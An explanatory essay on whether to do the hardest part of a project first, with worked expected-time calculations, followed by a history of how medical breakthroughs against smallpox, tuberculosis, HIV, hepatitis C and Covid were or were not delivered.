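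This mechanism worked quickly in computer science in October 2026, when OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long a standard logic problem must take to solve. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), two other researchers had posted simpler versions of the proof by Wednesday of that week, and OpenAI had arranged for three leading experts to check and study it. Nobody had to plead for volunteers, because these experts already had the skills, could do the work at their desks and stood to gain recognition. A nurse considering a job in a remote village has much weaker reasons to hurry.

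Money also helps sooner when it can quickly buy what is missing. A ministry that receives a large grant can order refrigerators within weeks, but training new nurses takes years. A successful trial can mobilise opponents as well as supporters. Coal companies, for example, have much more reason to campaign against solar panels once the panels are cheap.

Above all, the mechanism works only if doubt was holding people back. Doubt was not the main obstacle to aspirin use, since American doctors already knew that aspirin prevented strokes and many eligible patients still went without it. Another successful trial would probably have changed very little.

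## Should the hardest part be done first?

When doubt about one part of a project holds back everything else, it seems sensible to settle that part first. Astro Teller, who runs X, the lab where Google's parent company Alphabet tries out risky inventions, made this a rule in *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016). He imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He says the team should spend no time on the pedestal, because anyone can build one and it is worthless without the monkey. Teller expects some people to start with the pedestal anyway, because when the boss asks about progress, a well-made pedestal makes a better impression than a list of failed ways to train a monkey.

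Annie Duke, who writes about decisions, adds in *Monkeys and the Reverse Salient* that every dollar spent on the easy part (the pedestal) makes it harder to quit when the hard part (training the monkey) turns out to be impossible. *The hard part first* (Seth's Blog, 2023) suggests that a leader who wants to reduce risk should start with the hard part, but one who wants commitment should leave it until last, because early successes and money already spent will keep people going. They will also keep people going when they ought to stop, which is the problem Duke describes.

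Teller's rule supports doing the technical work first only when that work is the hardest part, so anyone who uses the rule to defend technical research has to show that the research is the hardest part. For example, X's Foghorn team found a way to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel, and Teller calls building the core technology relatively straightforward. The hard part was finding out whether the fuel could compete on price. X would stop funding the project unless the team could show within five years that the fuel could, and the team eventually ended the project itself.

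### Why the easier task sometimes comes first

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt used to begin his projects with the easiest tasks, but he often met a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and had to throw the easy work away. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (Steinhardt, 2018) also rejects starting with the hardest task, because people call a task hard both when it is likely to fail and when it takes a long time. A short task that nobody has tried before should come before a long calculation of a familiar kind, because the short task is more likely to fail, and finding that out first could save days of calculation. Steinhardt advises starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

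One way to choose the order is to work out how much time an early failure would save. Suppose a project needs two tasks to succeed. The easy one takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and the hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy task gives a 10% chance of saving 240 minutes, or 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard task gives a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 on average. So the easy task should come first, even though the hard one is six times as likely to fail. If the hard task took only 2 hours, the order would reverse.

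The general rule for two tasks takes a few lines of algebra. Both must succeed, they don't affect each other, and people learn whether a task has failed only when they finish it. Let the tasks take times *T*₁ and *T*₂ and have chances of success *p*₁ and *p*₂. If task 1 comes first, the team always spends *T*₁ on it and goes on to task 2 only if it succeeds, so the expected time is *T*₁ + *p*₁*T*₂. The other order takes *T*₂ + *p*₂*T*₁. Task 1 should come first when

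*T*₁ + *p*₁*T*₂ < *T*₂ + *p*₂*T*₁.

Rearranging gives

(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *T*₁ > (1 − *p*₂) ÷ *T*₂.

The team should start with the task that has the higher chance of failure per unit of time. Anyone can build Teller's pedestal, so its chance of failure is zero and it comes last, however quick it is to build.

Suppose engineers want to develop a device that captures carbon dioxide at power stations, and owners will install it only if a treaty obliges them to. The engineering takes 10 years and has a 50% chance of success, while negotiating the treaty takes 2 years and has a 60% chance. The engineering is harder in both senses. But starting with it takes

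10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 years

on average, while starting with the treaty takes

2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 years.

Divided by years of work, the chance of failure is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 for the treaty and 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 for the engineering. The treaty should therefore come first unless its chance of success is above 90%. People who say that the rest will be easy need to show that the chance is that high, not just that the treaty is the easier task.

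The order of the tasks doesn't change the chance that both succeed (30%) or the time success takes (12 years). It changes only how much work people do on a project that fails, which matters a lot to a laboratory with other projects waiting and much less to engineers with nothing else to do.

Steinhardt's other method allows for failures that show up partway through a task. If the chance of hitting a fatal obstacle is the same in every hour, the rate is

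λ = ln(1 ÷ *p*) ÷ *T*,

as Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* sets it out, and the task with the highest rate comes first. The easy task above has a rate of 0.21 per hour and the hard one 0.23, so the hard task now narrowly wins. The answer changes because a hard task that is going to fail will probably do so well before the 4 hours are up. For the carbon device, both methods put the treaty first.

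Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that sorting independent tasks by cost divided by chance of failure, lowest first, gives the best order for any number of tasks. Steinhardt thought the time-saved method became unmanageable with more than a few tasks, because ten tasks can come in more than 3.6 million orders, but sorting makes it unnecessary to check them all. When the tasks are linked, finding the best order is NP-complete. Real tasks often are linked. For example, a government that loses interest in the research will probably lose interest in the treaty as well.

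### Testing a part without finishing it

A team can learn whether a task is possible without completing it. Steinhardt recommends quickly checking every part of a project before carrying out any of them. For example, a researcher who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand entries and read some of them before spending weeks on the rest.

This can bring part of the hard task back to the front. Suppose a one-year study would expose four-fifths of the cases in which the carbon device is impossible. The project then survives the study 60% of the time. If the team does the study, then the treaty and then the full 10 years of engineering, the expected time is

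1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.8 years,

compared with 8 years without the study. So the best start is a small piece of the technical work, followed by the treaty. A choice between "technical first" and "social first" leaves this plan out.

After more than a year of little progress, Steinhardt began finishing a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped. This is one person's experience, and he acknowledges that the probabilities in his examples are made up. Still, people who can't say whether a treaty has a 50% or 70% chance of success can often tell that two years of talks will resolve more uncertainty than two years of work on a ten-year engineering project.

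The two-task rule also leaves out the possibility that success in one task makes the other easier. Suppose a working device would raise the treaty's chance of success from 60% to 90%. Starting with the engineering still takes 11 years on average, but the project now succeeds 45% of the time instead of 30%. Over many such projects, a team would spend about 24 years of work per success, compared with 27 if it started with the treaties, so the engineering should come first. But if a working device raised the treaty's chance only to 80%, the treaty should still come first.

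### When nobody announces the failure

Research seldom fails on a fixed date, so people usually have to decide how long to keep trying when a solution hasn't arrived. *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals* (Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc, 2026), a preliminary working paper, analyses this situation.

In the main model, a project pays a reward *R* only if the team completes every part. Each part is possible with probability *p*, independently of the others. Work on a possible part succeeds at random at a constant rate λ, so it takes 1 ÷ λ years on average. Work on any part costs *c* per year, and the team may switch parts or quit at any time. The team values a later reward less than an earlier one.

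A team that has worked on a part for *t* years without success should believe that the part is possible with probability

*q* = *pe*^(−λ*t*) ÷ (*pe*^(−λ*t*) + 1 − *p*).

If this is the only part left, the team should quit once *q*λ*R* falls to *c*, because the chance of getting the reward in another year is then worth no more than the year's work costs. Suppose the reward is worth 1,000 years of costs, and the part has an even chance of being possible and takes ten years on average if it is. The team should keep trying for 46 years. By then *q* is about 1%, and another year offers roughly one chance in a thousand of success. If the part took one year on average, the team should quit after seven years.

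Smirnov and colleagues prove that the team should work on one part until it either succeeds or abandons the whole project. Every fruitless year on the monkey makes the pedestal less likely to be useful, so the team has no reason to switch to it. The proof assumes that the team doubts whether the parts are possible. If the team knows that they are possible and doubts only how long they will take, switching parts before finishing one can be the best plan.

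Smirnov and colleagues agree with Teller that a lower chance of being possible is a reason to do a part first, but speed is a reason too. However difficult the monkey is, the pedestal should come first if there is any doubt that it can be built and the team can build it quickly enough. When the reward is sufficiently large, the team should start with the part that has the highest λ and consider the chance of being possible only to break a tie. Teller's rule therefore does worst on moonshots, the high-reward projects he intended it for. The reason is roughly that people who hope for an enormous reward will persist with a slow, impossible task for decades, so they should first find out whether any of the quicker parts is impossible.

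The order matters less in practice than this result suggests. Suppose the monkey has a 50% chance of being trainable and, if it is, takes ten years on average to train, while the pedestal has a 99% chance of being possible and takes one year. The team discounts the future at 3% a year. By Smirnov and colleagues' formulas, the monkey should still come first if the reward is worth 1,000 years of costs. At 10,000 years, the pedestal should come first, but starting with it adds only about three weeks' costs to the value of a project worth more than 3,600 years of costs. When the reward is that large, almost any order is fine as long as the team keeps going.

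Teller's rule also holds whenever the pedestal is certain to be possible. For the remaining cases, Smirnov and colleagues suggest a shortcut. The team divides the chance of failing to complete each part by the expected cost of trying, and starts with the part that has the highest ratio. This is the two-task rule, adjusted for when the team would give up. The researchers tested the shortcut on thousands of random two-part projects at each of twelve reward levels, and it picked the best order for at least 97.5% of the projects worth starting.

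Lack of success may also mean only that the team chose a bad approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can spend resources to think up new approaches to a single problem, some of which can never work. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, returning to an abandoned approach is never worthwhile. If not, the best plan alternates between new approaches and old ones, because further failures suggest that the problem is hard and that an old approach may have needed more time. Wu doesn't consider the order of different tasks. But if diplomats can't tell a badly drafted treaty from an impossible one, two years of failed talks are weaker grounds for cancelling the engineering than the two-task rule assumes.

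### When part of a solution is still useful

All these calculations assume that the project is worthless unless every part succeeds. Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated this assumption under *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post written mainly for AI alignment researchers. In the post's example, a plan requires solving problems A, B and C. If C turns out to be unsolvable, the work on A was wasted, however pleasant or productive it felt. The post allows for starting with A if that will help with C or show whether C can be solved.

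One commenter answered that a frightening C is a reason to reconsider the goal before starting on C. The commenter would do C first only if the whole problem can be solved, people couldn't get most of the benefit without C, and there is no easy way to check whether their plans for A and B would work. The commenter thought this combination "barely ever happens".

The commenter's example was a company that runs an app for booking childcare. It has to attract parents and nurseries, check that the nurseries are licensed, and keep a calendar of bookings. The hardest part would be keeping the calendar always correct and always available, even when somebody's internet connection fails. Computer scientists have proved that no system can guarantee this, so if the company insisted on solving it first, it would never open. It can do perfectly well with a calendar that is occasionally out of date.

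The post's author replied that a childcare company can earn some money even if it only half-solves its problems, and that the advice applied only to goals that need every part. The author thought alignment was one of those goals, because an AI system built on a 90% solution would still kill everyone. The commenter considered that an open question, and added that good solutions to A and B might make up for a weak C or become part of a different plan.

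The author's reply makes the advice defensible but limits it to far fewer cases, since even a vaccine that reaches only half the population does a lot of good.

Partial success can also change which part should come first. In the carbon example, the device might be worth developing even without a treaty, because a few countries would require it anyway. Engineering would then continue even if the treaty failed, so starting with the treaty would no longer have a chance of saving ten years of engineering. It would take 12 years in every case, while starting with the engineering would still take 11 on average. So the treaty should come first only if the device is useless without it. Solar panels are clearly useful without a treaty, because people buy them for the electricity.

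### Work that can't wait its turn

The two-task rule counts the years that people work and ignores the years that everybody else waits. With separate teams, the engineers and the diplomats could start on the same day. If the engineers stop when the treaty fails, the diplomats work for 2 years and the engineers for an average of

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 years,

a total of 8.8. That is only 0.8 years more work than doing the treaty first, and if both succeed, the device is ready after 10 years instead of 12. For a problem that does serious harm every year, this is a bargain.

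*A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025) describes a simulated research project with fifteen tasks and a deadline of 156 weeks. When no task had to wait for another, the simulated team finished in about half that time. This result depends largely on the tasks being independent, which is rarely true of a whole project. But engineering and diplomatic work are often independent of each other, because they need very few of the same people.

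The best tasks to start early are slow ones, such as training nurses, even if they are easy. Training nurses before a vaccine exists carries a fairly small risk, since they can treat other diseases. Building a freezer designed for one particular vaccine is riskier because it may have no other use.

### Mistakes about which part is hardest

In September 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright gave a lecture to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901). He divided the problem of flying into wings, engines and balance, and thought others had already partly solved the first two. Once somebody solved balance, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived", because all other difficulties were minor.

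Wright admired Otto Lilienthal, a German who saw that balance should be solved first. Others had built expensive engines for machines that nobody could control. Lilienthal jumped off hills with a pair of wings, using gravity instead of an engine, and made about two thousand flights. His approach fit both Teller's rule and Steinhardt's, since balance was the part most likely to fail and a glider was a cheap way to test it. The tests were dangerous, though, and Lilienthal died in a fall.

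The Wrights were right to begin with balance but wrong to expect the other problems to be easy. *The Early History of the Airplane* reports that their gliders of 1900 and 1901 lifted much less than the published tables of air pressure predicted. They eventually threw out the tables and measured nearly fifty wing shapes themselves. They had also expected to borrow a theory of propellers from ship engineers, but the engineers had none, and the brothers took several months to work one out. They had not fully solved balance by their first powered flights either, and in 1904 their machine still sometimes rolled over in a turn, whatever the pilot did.

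The brothers found the fault in the wings early because a glider tests wings and balance together. Similarly, a trial in a single village can test a vaccine's packaging, the clinic's refrigerator and the parents' willingness to come, and it may show that the part everybody took for granted fails. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) is one mathematical study of the general problem of running tests in batches.

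X had trouble of this kind with Loon, a project to bring the internet to remote places with balloons in the stratosphere. By Loon's own account, its engineers did several things that people had thought impossible, and one balloon stayed up for 321 days. X's parent company still closed the business in 2021, after nine years of work. In *Loons Final Flight* (2021), Teller blamed how long and risky it would be to make Loon profitable. Via Satellite's *Alphabet Shutters Loon Venture* (2021) quotes Loon's chief executive, who wrote that the company had not found a way "to get the costs low enough". Foghorn's team had treated cost as the hardest part from early on. Loon's engineers may not have had that choice, because nobody could estimate the cost of the service without knowing how long a balloon would last.

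Sometimes the people who will use a technology have to help define the technical problem. Steinhardt describes working for a while on the statistical properties of an algorithm before realising that it wasn't flexible enough for realistic uses. Vaccine researchers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. They may spend ten years perfecting a vaccine that has to stay frozen and takes three doses because they didn't first spend a few weeks asking fifty village nurses what they can store and how often families come back.

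## What happened after medical breakthroughs

Before 1940, fighting disease in poor countries mostly meant expensive public works, such as draining swamps, which colonial governments were reluctant to fund. Several cheap products changed this within about ten years. Penicillin cured many bacterial infections, streptomycin worked against tuberculosis, and the insecticide DDT, once sprayed on the walls of a house, could keep killing the mosquitoes that landed there for up to six months. By 1950 almost every country had access to most of the new products, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Disease and Development* (2007). Life expectancy then rose faster than ever before in much of the world, which is probably the best evidence in medicine for the "once solved" argument.

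### Longer lives without higher incomes

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' life expectancy with their income per person at several dates. People in richer countries lived longer at every date, but life expectancy had also risen at every income level, so people in a poor country in the 1960s could expect to live longer than people in an equally poor country in the 1930s. Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the world's gain in life expectancy over that period. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that India in the late 1990s was about as poor as Britain had been in 1820, but had a life expectancy of 60 years, compared with Britain's 40.

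*Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022) covers 150 years and confirms that the curve shifted upward. It attributes longer lives to a combination of economic growth, public health care and medical knowledge. Growth alone would not explain why life expectancy kept rising between 1920 and 1970, since average incomes stagnated or fell in many countries for part of that time.

A rising curve doesn't show what raised it, so Acemoglu and Johnson tried to isolate the new medicines and insecticides. They collected countries' death rates from 15 infectious diseases around 1940, and the decade in which a major intervention against each disease became available. For each country and date, they then calculated

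predicted mortality = the country's 1940 death rates, added up over the diseases that still had no intervention.

Suppose that in 1940 a country lost 200 people per 100,000 to tuberculosis, which became treatable in the 1940s, and 50 to a disease that became treatable in the 1950s. Its predicted mortality is 250 in 1940, 50 in 1950 and zero in 1960. The intervention dates are the same for every country, so they don't depend on the strength of its economy or the competence of its government. If the interventions mattered, life expectancy should have risen most where death rates from the newly treatable diseases had been highest.

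In Acemoglu and Johnson's main sample of 47 countries, predicted mortality fell by an average of 470 deaths per 100,000 between 1940 and 1980. They estimate that this added about 10.5 years to life expectancy, almost two-thirds of the actual gain. Changes in predicted mortality were not correlated with changes in life expectancy before 1940, which suggests that the worst-affected countries were not already catching up. Between 1940 and 1960, deaths per 100,000 fell from 177 to 27 for tuberculosis and from 208 to 62 for pneumonia.

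The averages for rich and poor countries are just as striking:

| Countries, by income in 1940 | Life expectancy in 1940 | Life expectancy in 1980 | Typical growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 65.1 | 74.3 | 2.6-fold |
| Middle-income | 50.9 | 69.7 | 2.8-fold |
| Poor | 40.6 | 61.9 | 2.3-fold |

The gap in life expectancy between rich and poor countries fell from 24.5 years to 12.4, while the gap in income grew. Poor countries evidently could use the new medicines without first becoming rich. This supports the claim that solving the technical problem makes the remaining problems easier, because a government has to do much less to distribute a cheap drug than to drain a swamp.

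The two-thirds estimate is uncertain. When Acemoglu and Johnson allowed for the possibility that countries with different incomes in 1930 were already on different paths, the estimated effect fell by almost half. The interventions would then explain only about a third of the gain.

The intervention dates also coincide with new efforts to deliver medical advances. WHO began work in 1948 and, with UNICEF, ran many of the campaigns against malaria and smallpox. Acemoglu and Johnson count these organisations among the causes of the improvement in health, along with a growing belief that medical advances should reach everybody. Their method measures the combined effect of the inventions and the campaigns, so it can't show how much the inventions would have achieved alone.

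Malaria returned to several countries in the 1970s and 1980s, after international efforts weakened, governments restricted DDT, mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides, and parasites became resistant to drugs.

It is also unclear whether better health made the next problem, poverty, easier to solve. Acemoglu and Johnson found that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased a country's population by 1.7% to 2%, but total income grew much less, so income per person did not rise. Bloom, Canning and Fink dispute this because better health appeared to raise incomes once they accounted for countries' tendency to grow faster when they start further below their long-run income level. Either way, medical breakthroughs saved tens of millions of lives, and drugs such as streptomycin were developed for that purpose rather than to raise incomes.

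### Smallpox

The world had a smallpox vaccine for 181 years before it got rid of smallpox. The English doctor Edward Jenner first vaccinated a patient in 1796 and predicted that the practice would annihilate the disease. The last natural outbreak was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

*Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's history of the smallpox campaign, says that people everywhere feared the disease, so they took up vaccination eagerly. But many governments could not keep vaccination going, and the vaccine often failed in hot countries. These problems contributed more to the delay than lack of interest did. According to *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, another chapter, liquid vaccine lost its strength within a few days unless kept cold. Freeze-dried vaccine lasted more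 than a month in tropical heat.

Laboratories in France and what is now Indonesia were already making dried vaccine in the 1920s, but it was hard to produce and few countries used it until the late 1960s. Even then, much of it was poor. Of the 59 laboratories that replied to a 1967 WHO survey of freeze-dried vaccine makers, only 31 reported that their last three batches were all strong enough, and only 16 reported that all three stayed strong after four weeks at 37°C. Most vials held at least 100 doses, because large vials were cheaper to fill. Few manufacturers seem to have realised that a vaccinator in a small village had to throw away most of such a vial or keep it until it spoiled.

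The next improvement was a forked needle, which Benjamin Rubin of the American company Wyeth suggested making by grinding down the eye of a sewing needle. The prongs picked up just enough vaccine for one person, about a quarter of the usual amount, so the same supply protected four times as many people. A thousand needles cost $5, vaccinators could sterilise and reuse them, and Wyeth waived its royalties on needles made for WHO. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* reports that a villager could learn to use the needle in 15 minutes.

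In 1959, WHO's members voted to eradicate smallpox but provided hardly any money. Vaccinating everybody at risk would have cost an estimated $98 million, and in the early 1960s WHO spent about $0.5 million a year on the campaign. Its members voted for a larger effort only in 1966, after the United States promised support. The United States did so partly because President Johnson wanted a project to mark International Cooperation Year. The Soviet Union, which had first proposed the campaign, donated more than 80% of the vaccine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*.

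According to *Lessons and Benefits*, many senior officials thought the rest of the smallpox campaign would be simple, needing only general managers to buy enough vaccine and organise vaccinations. This is a clear case of people acting on the "once solved" argument. They were wrong partly because nobody yet understood how smallpox spread well enough to choose the right people to vaccinate.

The American doctor William Foege found a better method by accident. In early 1967 he faced an epidemic in eastern Nigeria before his main shipment of vaccine had arrived, so he used the little he had on people who had been close to patients, and the epidemic soon ended. Shortly afterwards, smallpox broke out in the Nigerian city of Abakaliki and infected 33 people, although a careful survey had found that 88% of the population was effectively vaccinated. Foege's method worked because patients became infectious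 only when they were too ill to move about much, they rarely infected more than three other people, and a vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease (Lane, 2006, *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*).

The smallpox campaign began to search for patients and vaccinate the people around them, which turned out to matter much more than vaccinating the whole population. Eastern Nigeria stopped the disease in five months, after vaccinating 750,000 of its 12 million people, or 6%.

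Finding people with smallpox took a lot of work with the public. Official reports included only about 5% of cases in Nigeria, so health workers went to markets and schools with pictures of the rash and asked who had seen it. Some families hid patients because the smallpox hospitals were so bad that isolation there seemed likely to kill them. The campaign let patients stay at home instead, and vaccinated the relatives who nursed them.

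The order of events suggests that better products reduced the organisational work needed to eradicate smallpox but did not eliminate it. In eastern and southern Africa, good dried vaccine and the new needle sharply reduced the disease even where national programmes were mediocre, and only three countries in the region still had it at the end of 1971. In South Asia, the vaccine and needle were not enough, and tens of thousands of health workers had to search for cases before the disease disappeared in 1974 and 1975.

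The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million from 1967 to 1979. According to the Center for Global Development, the United States recoups its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against the disease or treat it. Rich countries therefore had a financial interest in eradication long before they paid for it.

Smallpox took that effort even though it was an unusually easy target. It had a distinctive rash and no animal host, survivors were immune for life, and the vaccine tolerated heat. *Lessons and Benefits* calls this combination unique among human infections.

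### Tuberculosis

Tuberculosis lacks most of these advantages. Its main symptom is a cough, which has many other causes, and people can carry the bacteria for decades before they fall ill. Selman Waksman's laboratory discovered streptomycin in 1944, but the bacteria soon became resistant to it, so doctors learned to combine several drugs. The usual course now takes six months, and patients have to keep taking the pills even though they often feel better within weeks.

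Timely tuberculosis treatment has saved about 86 million lives since 2000, according to *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降* (王, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. According to the same report, 10.6 million people still fell ill with the disease in 2025, and no other single infectious agent killed more people. *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026) puts the deaths at 1.13 million, more than eighty years after the discovery of streptomycin.

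Many of these patients never reach a doctor who recognises the disease. Health services reported 8.3 million new diagnoses in 2024, or 78% of the people who fell ill, according to The Independent's *Global tuberculosis diagnoses rise to a record, but deaths fall, WHO reports*. Treatment succeeds for roughly 88% of patients whose bacteria are not resistant. If that rate applied to everybody diagnosed, the share of sick people known to have been treated successfully would be

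0.78 × 0.88 = 0.69.

Some of the others get treatment that their doctors never report. But most of the loss occurs before treatment starts, so a drug that cured everyone who took it would raise the share only to 78%.

Tuberculosis deaths fell by 35% between 2015 and 2025, but the rate of new cases fell by only 14%, far short of WHO's target of 50%. The drugs are better at saving patients than at preventing infection, because people usually pass on the bacteria before they are diagnosed. WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025) also lists undernutrition, HIV, diabetes and smoking among the main risk factors, none of which tuberculosis drugs treat.

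Funding is also short. The world spent $6.6 billion on tuberculosis in 2025, 30% of the yearly target for 2027. Spending was up from $5.9 billion in 2024 (UN News, 2025), and WHO's *Amid challenges, countries increase domestic investment to protect progress against tuberculosis* (2026) reports that countries spent more of their own money as foreign donors cut back. Even when drugs are free, patients may lose wages and have to pay for travel to the clinic. Smith (2026), in *WHO report*, describes such costs as a major barrier to diagnosis and treatment. Among the 30 countries with the most tuberculosis, the share of people with any social protection, such as sickness benefits, ranges from 3.1% in Uganda to 94% in Mongolia.

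More research on tuberculosis could still help a great deal. The existing vaccine is a century old and doesn't reliably protect adults. A good one would prevent infections that clinics now find too late. Researchers have already cut treatment for many drug-resistant cases from eighteen months or more to six months.

### HIV

In 1996 doctors showed that three drugs taken together could keep HIV under control for years. The American death rate from AIDS fell by almost half the following year. But the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, and most people with HIV lived in Africa. In January 2003, President Bush said that only 50,000 of the more than four million Africans who needed the drugs were getting them. More than ten million people worldwide died of AIDS between 1996 and 2003.

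The price of HIV drugs fell before most patients got them. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year, at least 96% less than the original price. The price cut required no new scientific discovery, because Indian law at the time let companies copy the drugs. The standard treatment is now a single daily pill that costs less than $45 a year in poor countries.

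Some people had overestimated the difficulty of delivery. In 2001 the head of the American aid agency doubted that many Africans could take the pills on schedule, because they did not use clocks. In 2006 Edward Mills and colleagues combined the available studies and found that 77% of African patients took their drugs consistently enough, compared with 55% of North American patients. The African patients were among the first to get treatment and may have been unusually motivated, but the objection was clearly wrong. It can therefore also be a mistake to assume that the downstream problems must be hard.

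Even when HIV drugs were cheap, someone had to pay for them. In 2003 the United States created PEPFAR, a programme that initially promised $15 billion over five years for HIV in poor countries. It paid for clinics, laboratories and health workers as well as drugs. South Africa had the most patients of any country, but its president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed treatment. Better or cheaper drugs would not have removed that obstacle. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

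By the end of 2024, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV (77%) were receiving treatment, according to UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. AIDS-related deaths had fallen by 70% from their peak in 2004, but 630,000 people still died in 2024. In January 2025 the American government froze most foreign aid, and clinics in several countries closed or dismissed staff. UNAIDS estimated that a permanent end to support from PEPFAR, the American programme that funds HIV treatment abroad, could cause about four million additional deaths by 2029, even though the drugs would work as well as before.

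A better product can make HIV prevention easier to keep up. A daily pill that prevents infection has been available since 2012, but many people at risk find it hard to take every day, and some don't want a partner or parent to find the bottle. Gilead's lenacapavir is injected only twice a year. In a trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who got the injection caught HIV, while 16 of the 1,068 who were offered the older pill did. Most women in the pill group had stopped taking it regularly. The injection has the same advantage Weinberg saw in the IUD, which is that people have to make far fewer decisions.

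American regulators approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, in June 2025, and it cost about $28,000 a year in the United States. Gilead had already licensed six companies to make cheap versions for 120 countries, and two manufacturers agreed to charge about $40 a year from 2027. The first shipments reached Eswatini and Zambia in November 2025, and other African countries began offering the injection in 2026. Lenacapavir reached Africa far faster than HIV treatment drugs had, probably because campaigners, manufacturers and donors had learned from the earlier delay.

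PEPFAR and the Global Fund, another large donor, first planned to reach two million people within three years. About 1.3 million people catch HIV every year, and nobody can predict who they will be, so the injection has to reach many more people than that to prevent most infections. The licences also exclude Brazil and several other middle-income countries where volunteers took part in the trials.

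### One cure for hepatitis C, and very different results

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly destroys the liver. American regulators approved the drug sofosbuvir in December 2013, and within a few years doctors could cure more than 95% of patients with about twelve weeks of pills. At first a course of treatment cost $84,000 in the United States.

Egypt had one of the highest hepatitis C infection rates in the world, largely because an earlier government campaign against a parasitic disease had reused syringes. In 2014 it persuaded Gilead to sell a course of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir for about $900. Egyptian companies then made their own versions, and the price eventually fell below $100. Between October 2018 and April 2019, the government tested almost 50 million people and offered free treatment to those who had the virus. The share of Egyptians with hepatitis C fell from about 10%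 to 0.4% in a little over a decade, according to WHO.

Other countries have had the same cure but treated a much smaller share of infected people. WHO estimated that, by 2022, doctors around the world had diagnosed only 36% of people with hepatitis C and treated 20%. About 50 million people still had the virus. Pakistan also makes cheap versions of the drugs, but nearly nine million people there were infected, more than in any other country, and most had not been diagnosed. In the United States, many state health programmes for the poor refused to pay for the cure until patients had serious liver damage or had stopped drinking and using illegal drugs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that only about a third of the Americans diagnosed over the previous decade had been cured or had cleared the virus without treatment.

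Egypt's success depended on its government, but its high infection rate also made the campaign more worthwhile. The cost of finding one patient by testing everybody is

cost per patient found = cost of one test ÷ share of people infected.

If a test costs $2 and 5% of people have the virus, finding each patient costs $40. If 0.5% have it, the cost is $400, more than the drugs cost in Egypt. A country with few infections has to test mainly people who are more likely to have the virus, such as people who inject drugs, many of whom have good reasons to avoid officials.

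### Covid-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating people eleven months later. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in the first year of vaccination, or 19.8 million including deaths not recorded as Covid. John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated that vaccines had prevented only about 2.5 million deaths through most of 2024, mainly because they assumed that far fewer unvaccinated people would have died.

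By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries. Rich countries had ordered most of the early supply in advance, and India, whose manufacturers were supposed to make many of the doses for poor countries, had stopped exports for months during its own epidemic. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccinating 20% of people in every poor country by then would have prevented 45% more deaths in those countries than the vaccines actually did.

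Increasing the supply of Covid vaccines solved only part of the problem. In December 2021 alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because the doses would expire before anyone could use them. By late 2023, about two-thirds of people worldwide had completed a first course of vaccination, but only about a third of people in the poorest countries had. By then, many people had already caught Covid and saw little reason to get vaccinated.

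Part of the storage problem had a technical solution. The Pfizer vaccine originally had to be kept at about −70°C, which few clinics could manage. Within six months, further tests showed that it would last a month in an ordinary refrigerator. But easier storage didn't persuade people who distrusted the vaccine, including the millions of Americans who refused a free dose.

### Which obstacles gave way

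For most of these diseases, delivery has taken longer than the search for an effective product:

| Disease | Cause identified | First effective product | Delivery since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1882 | 1944 | 78% of new patients diagnosed after 80 years |
| HIV | 1983 | 1996 | 77% on treatment after 28 years |
| Hepatitis C | 1989 | 2013 | 20% treated after 9 years |
| Covid-19 | January 2020 | December 2020 | 67% vaccinated after 3 years |

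This doesn't prove that delivery was harder, because delivery is never quite finished and several of these campaigns started years late. The hepatitis C pills also depended on decades of research into other viruses, including HIV, that the table leaves out.

Of the problems that remained, high prices were solved fastest. HIV drugs and hepatitis C drugs both became at least 96% cheaper for some poor countries within a few years, although the pills were much the same. Competition and hard bargaining caused most of the drop, so price was more a political and legal problem than a technical one. A technologist who assumes that a high price means the product needs more research may be working on the wrong problem.

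Better products partly made up for weak health services. Dried vaccine, the forked needle, the single daily pill and the twice-yearly injection all left less for a clinic or a patient to do. Sometimes much of what people call the delivery problem is a fault in the product. Yet only 58% of eligible Americans took aspirin or a similar drug, which is already about as simple as a product can be.

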